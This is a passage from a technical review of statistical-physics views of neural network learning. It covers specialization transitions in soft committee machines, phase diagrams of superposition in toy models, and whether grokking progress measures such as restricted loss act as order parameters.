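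The escape is still a departure from a saddle, like the takeoff of the two-weight network. The difference R − S grows exponentially, with a time constant of 15.2/η for two hidden units, or 152 when η is 0.1. Growing from 10⁻¹² to order 1 takes about 28 time constants, or t ≈ 4,200. Saad and Solla drew their initial overlaps from the range 0 to 10⁻¹². Random weight vectors with N inputs have overlaps of order 1/√N, so a randomly initialized network would need about 10²⁴ inputs to start that close to symmetry. With 1,000 inputs, the same estimate gives t ≈ 500. Increasing N therefore delays the escape but doesn't make it steeper, just as smaller initial weights did for the two-weight network.

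### The equilibrium transition

The same symmetry breaks at a true phase transition when the student reaches equilibrium on a fixed training set. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998) gave each set of student weights a probability proportional to e^(−βPε_t), where P is the number of training examples, ε_t is the average training error and 1/β is a temperature. They fixed each weight vector's length at 1, so overlaps range from −1 to 1.

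Their control parameter is α = βP/(NK), the number of examples per student weight multiplied by β. In the limit of high temperature and large N, the student settles at the lowest point of

f = αKε − s,

where s is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that has the given overlaps. More data increases the importance of the error, while s favors unspecialized weights, simply because there are more of them. For two units, with C the overlap between the two student vectors,

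s = ½ ln[1 + C − (R + S)²] + ½ ln[1 − C − (R − S)²].

Setting the slopes of f to zero gives R = S ≈ 0.48 at α = 20. At α = 25, R is about 0.61 and S about 0.36, and at α = 30 they are about 0.73 and 0.24. R and S begin to differ at α ≈ 23.7, and just above that point R − S grows as the square root of the distance from it. This is a second-order transition, with a kink in the learning curve.

With three or more units, the transition is first-order. In a two-unit student, swapping the units exchanges R and S, so f can contain only even powers of R − S, like Landau's polynomial in the magnetization. With three units, exchanging R and S would give a state in which each unit has a smaller overlap with one teacher unit than with the other two. No relabeling of the specialized state produces this state, so odd powers are allowed and R − S can jump. For five units, a specialized state appears at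 α ≈ 44.3 and becomes more stable than the unspecialized state at 46.6, but the unspecialized state persists until 62.8. Simulations with 50 inputs at moderate temperature showed qualitatively the same behavior.

Biehl and his coauthors describe these transitions as counterparts of the online plateaus, because both come from the same symmetry. In equilibrium, however, changing α changes which state is stable, whereas in the online run the specialized state is the best one throughout and the student just needs time to reach it.

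The kind of transition also depends on the activation function. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, studied students with many hidden units, though far fewer than inputs. With S-shaped activations such students have a first-order transition, but with ReLU it is second-order, at

P/(NK) = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

That is 6.9 examples per weight at β = 1 and 0.57 as the temperature goes to zero. The calculation assumes a particular symmetric form for the overlaps and does not establish whether less symmetric solutions would replace it.

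In these models, R − S meets the physicist's conditions for an order parameter. The amount of data is the control parameter, a symmetry breaks, and the change becomes sharp in the limit of many inputs.

### When the student is as wide as its input

The theory above applies only when there are few overlaps, or when many overlaps follow a simple pattern. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) let the number of hidden units k grow in proportion to the number of inputs d. The overlap matrix then grows too, so they tracked the distribution of its entries rather than each entry.

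For common activations such as ReLU, the loss fell in two stages before any unit specialized. The student first learned the linear part of the teacher's function and then the quadratic part, while individual overlaps stayed near 1/√d, the size expected by chance. In the third stage, the loss fell again as some student units specialized, meaning that they lined up with particular teacher units.

They measured alignment using the one-to-one matching of student and teacher units that gives the largest total overlap. At a fixed learning rate, their theory predicts that the number of steps before specialization grows with the number of units k as k^(1+r/2)/(log k)^((r−2)/2), where r depends on the activation function and is at least 3. For r = 3, going from 280 to 560 units makes the delay a little over five times as long. Simulations with up to 560 units followed the prediction, but they compared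 only the length of the delay across sizes and did not test whether the change becomes sharper.

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) predicts an equilibrium transition at a critical amount of data, above which a finite fraction of the student's weights align with the teacher's. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) explains that below this amount, the student can learn combinations of the teacher's weights without learning the individual weights.

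### Overlaps among a network's own features

Overlaps can also compare directions inside a single network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network that compresses n input features into m hidden dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, so the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between these directions. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature. When the network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

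They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. Two features that point in exactly opposite directions have D = 1/(1 + 1) = ½ each. An unrepresented feature has D = 0.

Their phase diagram is for two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature has importance 1. They varied the importance I of the second and the probability p that each feature is active. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the results of the rest. They also compared three candidate solutions by calculation. The losses below allow a bias only for the ignored feature.

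| Weights W | What the network does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | ignores the second feature | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| [0, 1] | ignores the first feature | p/3 − p²/4 |
| [1, −1] | stores both in opposite directions | (1 + I)p²/6 |

The opposed pair makes errors only when both features are active at once, so its loss falls as p² when features become rarer. When the two features are equally important, it has the lower loss if p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. When the second feature has an importance of 0.1, it has the lower loss only if p is below 0.16.

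Elhage and colleagues color the diagram by the length of W₂ and by how much the other feature overlaps with it, without naming an order parameter. The overlap W₁·W₂ best fits the standard definition of one, because it is 0 when the dimension represents only one feature and −1 in superposition. D₂ distinguishes all three solutions, with values of 0, 1 and ½. The control parameters are I and p, which are properties of the data. At I = 1 the two features are equivalent, so a network that keeps only one of them breaks the symmetry between them.

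The paper calls the change first-order because the loss curves of different solutions cross, which puts a kink in the lowest loss. A footnote defines "phase change" as a discontinuous change, not one that arises in the limit of infinite system size. Exact minimization can produce a kink in a system of any size, as it does with weight decay in the two-weight network.

However, the lowest loss on a short list of fixed candidates always has a kink where the best candidate changes, so the calculation can't rule out a smooth path between the candidates. For example, at equal importance and p = 0.65, [1, 0] has the lowest loss on the list, but giving the second feature a weight of −0.05 and raising the first weight by about 1% lowers the loss slightly. The trained networks could use such intermediate weights, so they are better evidence for a jump. In a larger example, the researchers also followed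 two competing arrangements, a pentagon and two opposed pairs, past the point where their losses cross, as a first-order transition requires.

They also saw features jump between values of D during a single training run, with I and p fixed. Stopping training too early can also distort the phase diagram. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reran the experiment and found apparent superposition in networks with enough dimensions for every feature. This happened when features were very sparse and training lasted only 1,500 steps. After 8,000 steps, each feature had its own dimension.

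Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, add the missing large-system limit. They give all features the same importance and, in the main experiments, the same probability of being active, then vary the width m. Their order parameter is r/n, the fraction of features that the network represents, where

r = (Σ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ‖W_i‖⁴.

If k features have equal length and the rest have length zero, r = k. With 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time, narrow networks represented some features and dropped the others, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The fraction represented rose continuously with width until it reached 1. The permutation symmetry among features is therefore broken below the critical width and intact above it, and 1 − r/n is zero in the symmetric phase.

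The critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. Guo and colleagues state that the transition is strictly sharp only when E and m are both large and n is much larger than both. Their networks are in superposition on both sides of the transition, because r is always greater than m. So in this model the phases can be distinguished by the number of represented features, but not by the presence of overlaps between features.

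### Real networks have no known teacher

A theory can define a teacher, as Rubin and colleagues do for grokking, but a network trained on text or images has no known correct weight vectors. Any overlap with a "learned" direction then depends on how researchers choose that direction.

The network's own final weights are the easiest reference vector to choose, but a poor one. The overlap with them, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, always ends at 1, whatever happens during training. If a large number of weights start at zero and take random steps unrelated to any data, the network learns nothing, yet after t of T steps the scaled overlap is about √(t/T). This curve rises from zero with infinite slope, like the magnetization just below the critical temperature.

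Searching for the best-matching direction after training causes a related problem, because the best match can have a large overlap by chance. The largest of k random overlaps in d dimensions is roughly √(2 ln k/d), and Zhou and colleagues highlight only overlaps above this value. For their simulation with 200 units and 50 inputs, the formula gives 0.46, so an overlap of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. For 100,000 candidate directions in 1,000 dimensions, it gives about 0.15. An experimenter can avoid both problems by choosing the direction from one training run and measuring the overlap in another.

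An experimenter who doesn't know the teacher could compare two students instead. In the ReLU theory, Afanah and Rosenow calculate the overlap between corresponding units of two students that learn independently from the same examples, minus the overlap between units that do not correspond. This difference becomes nonzero at the same critical amount of data as R − S, but it grows linearly instead of as a square root. Two students can resemble each other because they fit the same peculiarities of a small training set, so agreement between them does not prove that either has found the underlying rule. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* tracks the student-student difference and R − S separately.

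Finding the corresponding units takes another search, and a one-to-one match may not exist. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) describes a four-unit student learning from a two-unit teacher. After specialization, two student units copy each teacher unit, so the student units within each pair remain interchangeable.

Some reference directions are available before training. A follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends feature dimensionality to individual training examples and examines how the result changes with dataset size. A language model's vocabulary is also known before training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that overlaps in trained toy models have a typical size of about 1/√m, where m is the width, and that the loss in strong superposition depends mainly on a weighted sum of their squares. At that rate,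 the typical overlap falls smoothly from 0.03 at a width of 1,024 to 0.016 at 4,096, with no sign of a transition.

The same work compares this theory with open language models by treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. The feature's direction is the token's vector in the output layer, so no reference has to be chosen after the fact. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the analysis does not measure the intermediate layers, where features do not come with labels.

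## Progress measures for grokking

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers know what a trained network should look like inside. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P. With P = 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Small networks soon answer every training example correctly but still get most other pairs of numbers wrong. Much later, test accuracy rises quickly to nearly 100%. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this delay on small algorithmic tasks and named it grokking. They also found that networks given fewer training examples need more training before they generalize.

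The sudden rise in test accuracy during grokking looks like a phase transition when plotted against training time. A progress measure changes steadily while test accuracy is still flat, so it tracks learning before test accuracy improves.

### Hidden progress on parities

The term "progress measure" comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). Their networks received strings of n bits, each +1 or −1, and had to output the product of k particular bits without being told which ones mattered. Knowing only some of the k bits does not help, because the product of any other set of bits is uncorrelated with the answer. The networks stayed near 50% error for a long time and then solved the task quickly.

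Barak and colleagues traced the progress in training to a small difference in the average slope of the loss between relevant and irrelevant bits, which they call the Fourier gap. Training amplifies this gap step by step. The results suggest that training does not find the relevant bits by random search. In a million trials, no run succeeded very early, as some would by luck, and the time to success depended much more on the initial weights than on the order of the examples.

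"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" defines a progress measure as a number, computed from the state of training, that predicts when training will succeed. Its example is the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew while the loss was on a plateau, and it behaved differently when the network trained on random labels.

A simplified network in the same paper shows how weights can grow from the start of training while the error barely changes for most of it. The network multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate block of m bits that contains one relevant bit. If every weight starts at 1, the relevant weights follow dw/dt = w^(k−1) and the others stay constant. For k = 3 this gives w = 1/(1 − t). The error stays close to 50% until w is comparable to √m, the typical size of the rest of the sum. It falls below 49% after about 67% of the total training time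 when m = 100, and after about 97% when m = 10,000. Barak and colleagues proved that this share tends to 100% as m grows, for any k of 3 or more. As with a shrinking initialization, the change becomes sharp relative to the wait before it, but the limit does not create a second settled state.

### The algorithm inside a small transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, applied the idea to addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs. The model had 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. They trained it for 40,000 epochs with strong weight decay, using the full training set at each step. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

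They then worked out what the trained network computes:

1. The embedding places each number a on several circles, as cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113 and k is the frequency.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values for a and b and combine the products into cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), using the addition formulas of trigonometry.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score close to a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. The score is highest when c is the correct remainder.

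The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the output. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, and deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Networks from four further runs with other random starting points used the same algorithm. Deleting their key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

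### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Both main progress measures apply these deletions to the network at earlier points in training. For each candidate answer, the scores for all pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 table, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves in a and b. The restricted loss is the loss after setting every term in this sum to zero except the constant term and the 20 terms for the key frequencies. This loss is low if the Fourier algorithm alone gives good answers.

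Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples with only the key frequencies removed. A memorized solution spreads over all the frequencies, so removing a few hardly affects it. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network relies on the Fourier algorithm even for examples it had already memorized.

| Quantity | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
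|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

The excluded loss rises for 8,000 epochs, more than half of the training time up to the end of cleanup, while test loss stays flat and test accuracy remains low. During this period the new algorithm is growing, but the memorized part still adds noise to the network's answers for unseen pairs. Weight decay later removes that noise.

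Two other quantities support this account. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, as expected if weight decay drives both. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the strength of a weight matrix is spread over frequencies, rises sharply during cleanup. It is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few have nearly all the strength. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, these networks did not grok.

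The key frequencies come from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes working backward like this as typical. It is less of a problem for restricted loss than for an overlap with a network's own final weights, because random drift toward those weights would not produce correct sums. Nanda and colleagues also describe a version that needs no finished network, the largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies, and report that its curves look broadly similar.

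These measures do less well at predicting when training will succeed, which is Barak and colleagues' standard. In all five runs memorization ended near epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general notion of criticality that would predict the transition.

### Can one quantity do both jobs?

A progress measure should reveal continuous change within a single training run, whereas an order parameter should separate phases across many runs at different settings, each trained long enough to settle. Showing that a quantity does one of these is therefore not evidence that it does the other.

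Continuity alone is also a weak requirement for a progress measure. The number of epochs completed rises steadily throughout the plateau but does not explain grokking. Restricted loss is informative because it isolates the part of the network that later produces the correct answers.

A single quantity can still be both a progress measure and an order parameter. In the soft committee machine, R − S is the difference between a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and its overlap with the others. It is a progress measure because it starts to grow before the error changes, and an order parameter because its settled value separates the two phases as the amount of data varies. The product of the weights in the two-weight network is also both, with weight decay varied instead of the amount of data.

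The missing evidence for restricted loss is a plot of its settled value against weight decay or the amount of data. Nanda and colleagues varied both, and found that less weight decay lengthened the delay before grokking and that with enough data the training and test losses fell together. But these results describe delays, and a long delay can look like a different phase if training stops too soon.

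### Does the choice of frequencies break a symmetry?

In addition modulo 113, multiplying every number by 3 keeps correct sums correct, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but it changes a wave of frequency k into a wave of a different frequency. Because 113 is prime, the right multiplier can turn any of the 56 frequencies into any other. The full addition table is therefore symmetric across all 56, and a network that keeps only five of them is less symmetric than its task.

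The random starting weights help determine which frequencies a network learns, much as a stray field determines which way a magnet points. One of Nanda and colleagues' runs settled on frequencies 40, 44 and 53, and another on 2, 9, 19 and 31. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that frequencies with a larger initial signal or gradient were more likely to survive. The training set also adds a bias, because relabeling the numbers turns one random selection of pairs into another. The symmetry between frequencies is therefore only approximate for any particular network.

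The Gini coefficient is a sensible measure of this symmetry breaking because it doesn't depend on which frequencies become dominant. It is about 0.03 for random 128-dimensional embeddings and lower for wider ones. It is 0.91 when five frequencies are equally strong and the other 51 are absent.

However, a network can generalize without breaking the symmetry. If it used all 56 frequencies equally, the sum of cosines would be 56 for the correct answer and −½ for every other answer, so it would add perfectly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network for P = 23 that comes closer to this case, in which each of the 512 neurons settles on a single frequency, but different neurons settle on different ones. Fourier concentration can therefore distinguish networks that use a few frequencies from those that use many, but both kinds can generalize. Also, in Nanda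 and colleagues' main run, the Gini coefficient rises sharply only after most of the algorithm has formed.

### Representation quality and the amount of data

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, came closer to a physicist's experiment by varying the amount of training data. Their toy network learns a vector E for each number. To add two numbers, it sums their vectors and passes the result to a second network, the decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose it has learned 6 + 8 = 14. If E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and answers correctly, even if that example was not in the training data. The four vectors then form a parallelogram.

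The representation quality index (RQI) is the number of such parallelograms in the learned vectors divided by the number in a perfect representation. It is 1 if the vectors are evenly spaced along a line and almost always 0 if they are random. In the toy model, the accuracy Liu and colleagues predicted from the learned vectors agreed well with the measured accuracy.

They also predicted how much data the network needs. Any two training examples with the same sum require the vectors to satisfy an equation, such as E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. With enough of these equations, the vectors must be evenly spaced, and the whole set can only be shifted or stretched. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the probability that the training set forces even spacing rises steeply when it contains about 40% of the 55 possible pairs. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to push the index above 0.95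 also changed sharply near 40%. Their theory attributes the wait to the slowest-decaying error in the spacing, whose decay rate is usually zero below the threshold and increases with more data above it.

This index is a better candidate for an order parameter than restricted loss. It has a real control parameter, its two extreme values mean different things, and its definition does not use test accuracy. But no obvious symmetry breaks at the threshold, and the main test used only ten numbers. A steep curve at one size could still be a crossover. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares sizes, but for a different quantity, the spectral head-tail contrast.

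Liu and colleagues also drew phase diagrams with learning rate on one axis and weight decay on the other. They sorted runs by when accuracy passed 90%:

| Region | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
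| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

Comprehension and grokking end in the same kind of state, so in physics they would be one phase. The boundary between them would move if the cutoff were 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. Memorization might be a separate phase, or it might contain slow runs that would generalize after step 100,000. In three of the diagrams for the toy model, grokking lies between comprehension and memorization. Critical slowing down would produce the same arrangement, because the delay would grow near a boundary beyond which the network never generalizes.

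*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that the amount of data separates two states. It proposes that memorizing and generalizing parts of a network compete, and that weight decay favors whichever produces larger outputs from weights of a given size. Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while generalizing does not, so at some critical size the two are equally efficient. The theory predicts that a network that has generalized can fall back to low test accuracy if training continues on too small a dataset. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in experiments and called it ungrokking. Because the change reverses with dataset size, it can't be just a slow approach to the final state, as a one-way change during training could be.

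### A test error that reaches exactly zero

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved two models of grokking exactly. In the simpler one, each example is a single number. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε, becoming exponentially rarer farther from the gap. The classifier has one trainable number, b, and labels everything above b as positive. During training, b moves exponentially toward x̄/(1 + λ), where x̄ is the average training input and λ is the weight decay. For b above ε, the test error is

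E = ½(1 − e^(ε−b)),

and it is exactly zero once b enters the gap.

If ε = 0.1, x̄ = 0, there is no weight decay, and b starts at 1, then b = e^(−t). With a smallest positive training example of 0.3, training error reaches zero at t = 1.2 and test error at t = 2.3. The grokking delay is the interval between these times. Just before test error reaches zero, it is proportional to the time remaining, so its critical exponent, the power to which the remaining time is raised, is 1.

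In the other model, the two classes fill balls in D dimensions. The exponent is (D + 1)/2 because a thin cap of height h, cut from such a ball by a plane, has a volume proportional to h^((D+1)/2).

Žunkovič and Ilievski call the change a second-order phase transition. The test error is nonzero before the change and zero after it, with a kink where it reaches zero in the simpler model. But the variable is training time, and b passes smoothly through the edge of the gap. The kink comes from the hard edge in the data, so with ε = 0 the same run would approach zero error without reaching it.

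Varying a setting can produce a kink in this model too. If x̄ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, b settles at 0.2/(1 + λ), so the final test error is positive for λ < 1 and zero for λ ≥ 1. Weight decay is then a proper control parameter. But no symmetry breaks, the kink does not require a large system, and the proposed order parameter is the metric it should explain. The paper does connect the model to a large system, by mapping a teacher-student problem with a local rule and very long inputs onto a classifier with only a few dimensions.

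The settled state also depends on which examples the training set contains. With two examples per class, ε = 0.1 and no regularization, only about 20% of random training sets lead to zero test error.

### Synergy between neurons

Restricted loss and the RQI both depend on knowing the structure of the task. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a measure that does not. They used the O-information of a set of n variables,

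Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σ_j [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)],

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Three copies of one random bit give Ω = +1, because they are redundant. Two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ give Ω = −1. No two of these bits reveal anything about each other, but any two determine the third, a relationship called synergy.

They trained networks with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, sorted the neurons into ten groups, and searched all combinations of the groups to find the most synergistic and the most redundant ones. With weak weight decay, synergy rose, fell, rose again, and then fell as test accuracy climbed. With stronger weight decay, it rose and fell only once.

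A quantity that rises and then falls does not distinguish the state before from the state after. Its peak looks more like the peak in a magnet's susceptibility, where the test for a transition is whether the peak grows with system size. All these networks had the same width, so these results can't show whether the peak passes that test.

Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy predicts grokking. The peak appeared at weight decays of 0.1 and 2, where the networks grokked, but not at 10 and 50, where they did not. They say the idea needs to be tested on more models and with statistical tests. They also trained the high-synergy neurons on their own, and these generalized, but the difference from the remaining neurons was not large in the networks with the clearest synergy peak.

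*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) measured O-information on a model's output scores instead of its hidden neurons, with different results. The scores became redundant at the transition on a task with images of clothing, but stayed synergistic on a second task, where generalization remained limited.

### Attempts to predict grokking

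Many recent measures change before test accuracy does, but this is weak evidence that they predict grokking. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) tracked a Fourier synchronization measure in 179 runs that grokked, across nine tasks. In every task, memorization of the training set preceded grokking by a wider average margin than synchronization did, yet memorization is not considered a sign that a network is about to generalize. The time of synchronization also barely predicted the time of grokking. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the two varied more from run to run than the grokking time itself did.

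The lead can also disappear on another task. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) adapted restricted and excluded loss to a network that classifies two numbers as having the same or different parity. In four runs with plateaus of at least 5,000 epochs, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. Barak and colleagues' weight-movement measure leveled off early and did not predict the fall in test loss. Even on modular addition, *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) found that restricted and excluded accuracy closely tracked test accuracy for P = 197. Its own measure, the prominence of the largest loop formed by the embeddings, rose from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25 at the same time as the network generalized.

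Lin and Wang had more success with an intervention. They changed the weight decay slightly for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded when the network generalized. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect. Later, stronger weight decay brought generalization forward and weaker weight decay delayed it, in proportion to the size of the change. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, and also held on sparse parities and modular addition. The effect resembles a susceptibility, but it is a change in a waiting time rather than in a settled state. It cannot serve as a warning because the experimenter has to wait for every altered run to generalize, and one example run required 3,310 altered runs.

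Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports a more regular lead. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the curvature of the loss across the path of training grew 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. Over 43 runs with widely varying learning rates, the lead was proportional to the grokking time raised to the power 1.27, so a run that took twice as long to grok had about 2.4 times the lead. Xu's new paper extends the analysis to two other tasks, including translating English commands into sequences of actions. Artificially increasing the curvature did not make grokking come sooner, which suggests that higher curvature is not enough to cause it.

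Other proposed measures are meant to work without knowledge of the task. *ILDR* (2026) divides the average squared distance between class centers by the spread within classes, both measured in the network's second-to-last layer. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that its general measures reveal hidden progress on parities, modular addition and related tasks, but are harder to interpret than task-specific ones. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses the entropy of a representation's spectrum both as a predictor of grokking and as an "order parameter".

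Researchers also have to measure an order parameter after the network has settled, and test accuracy is a poor guide to when that is. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of directions it uses, in networks whose total weight size was fixed at different values. At the moment of grokking, two neighboring settings had ranks of about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the ranks were about 42 and 12, a difference that was not visible at grokking. Compression took at least 10,000 steps longer than generalization.

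Truong then compared settled ranks across settings, as a physicist would. In a simple network for modular arithmetic, the settled rank fell with every increase in the permitted weight size, giving a rank correlation of −1.0. In a transformer, a test planned in advance found no such relationship, with a correlation of +0.14.

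## Grokking as a phase transition: theory and finite-size tests

Few studies of grokking compare settled networks across settings the way Truong did. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel calculated what such a comparison should show for very large networks, and concluded that grokking results from a first-order transition (*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, 2023). Later experiments on modular addition have produced conflicting evidence about this conclusion.

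### Networks trained to equilibrium

In their first model, a student network learns from a known teacher. Each input x has d independent Gaussian components with variance 1, and the teacher is a vector w* of length 1. The correct output is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with z = w*·x and ε = −0.3.

The student adds up the outputs of N hidden neurons, a₁ erf(w₁·x) + … + a_N erf(w_N·x). It can remove much of its error by learning only the linear term z, but the transition concerns the cubic term.

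Rubin and colleagues train with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every training step, until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The probability of any set of weights then no longer depends on the starting weights or the length of training.

Their order parameter is Φ = w·w*, the overlap between one hidden neuron and the teacher. The settings enter mainly through a single number, the effective interaction

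u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples, σ² is the strength of the noise, and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. Doubling the amount of data multiplies u by four, and so does halving σ².

The action, or negative log-probability, of an overlap Φ is

S(Φ) = d · [ Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π)(Φ²/q)(b − 2cΦ²/q)² ], with q = 1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ².

Here σ_w² sets the size of the input weights, and b and c are the errors that remain in the linear and cubic terms. The first part of the action comes from weight decay and favors Φ = 0. The second part favors alignment with the teacher, more strongly when the remaining errors are larger. The factor d in front has the same role as Λ in Lavie and colleagues' formula.

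When u is small, the lowest valley is at Φ = 0. When u reaches about 30.2, two outer valleys become as deep as the one at Φ = 0. Rubin and colleagues place them at roughly Φ = ±1, although the formula puts them nearer ±0.7 for the settings in their experiment. The outer valleys come in a pair because erf is odd, so reversing the signs of both w and a for one neuron leaves the network's output unchanged. A neuron that settles in one of the outer valleys breaks this symmetry.

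### The mixed phase

In the simplest kind of first-order transition, every neuron would now move to an outer valley. Here, however, the valleys' depths depend on b and c, which themselves depend on the neurons. When a few neurons align with the teacher, the network starts to learn the cubic term, c shrinks, and aligning becomes less favorable for the other neurons. The three valleys therefore stay equally deep over a range of u, while the share of neurons in the outer ones increases.

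Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapor condensing as its container shrinks. Each droplet relieves some of the pressure, so liquid and vapor coexist over a range of volumes. They distinguish three phases:

- Gaussian feature learning, in which every neuron fluctuates around Φ = 0
- a mixed phase, in which some neurons fluctuate around zero and others around the outer valleys
- a specialized phase, in which practically all neurons are in the outer valleys

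An individual neuron's overlap Φ jumps at this transition, but the network's output can change continuously because the share of aligned neurons can grow continuously from zero. A histogram of Φ across neurons therefore shows the jump better than an average does.

To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting with N = 700, n = 3,000 and d = 150. They varied σ² and increased N, n and d together while keeping u fixed. At larger sizes, a sharp change developed near σ² = 0.18, where the output began to include the cubic term. For the starting N, n and d, this σ² corresponds to u = 30.2, which agrees with the theory. The measured histograms of Φ also moved closer to the calculated action as size increased.

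Size matters in this formula because the height of the hills between the valleys is multiplied by d. At the transition, that height is only about 0.01 before the multiplication. With d = 150, the probability density at the top of a hill is still about a fifth of its value at the bottom of a valley. With d = 600, it would be about one five-hundredth.

The transition also affects how much data the network needs. Rubin and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic term. The trained networks began to learn it at 3,000 examples, because they had already found the teacher's direction by learning the easier linear term.

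### Modular addition, and what the theory leaves out

The second model is a two-layer network that learns addition modulo P and squares the input to each hidden neuron. The order parameter is now the squared strength of one Fourier frequency in a neuron's weights. When P is prime, all nonzero frequencies are equivalent, which reduces the problem to one equation. Rubin and colleagues solved this equation numerically for P = 401 and N = 1,000. As σ² falls, the mixed phase begins at about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The error falls by 30% over this range.

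These figures come from a calculation, not from trained networks. The model adds a sixth-power penalty on the weights, partly to keep the frequencies independent of one another. Rubin and colleagues do find that the predicted weights agree with the cosine waves Andrey Gromov had earlier found in trained networks.

The theory omits the delay and the gap between training and test error that define grokking in experiments. It describes only equilibrium, so it has no training time in which a delay could occur. It also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap. For modular addition it uses all P² pairs, so no pair is left to test on. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation removes the generalization effects of grokking, but they report that the same changes in the neurons also occur with finite datasets, where the gap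 exists.

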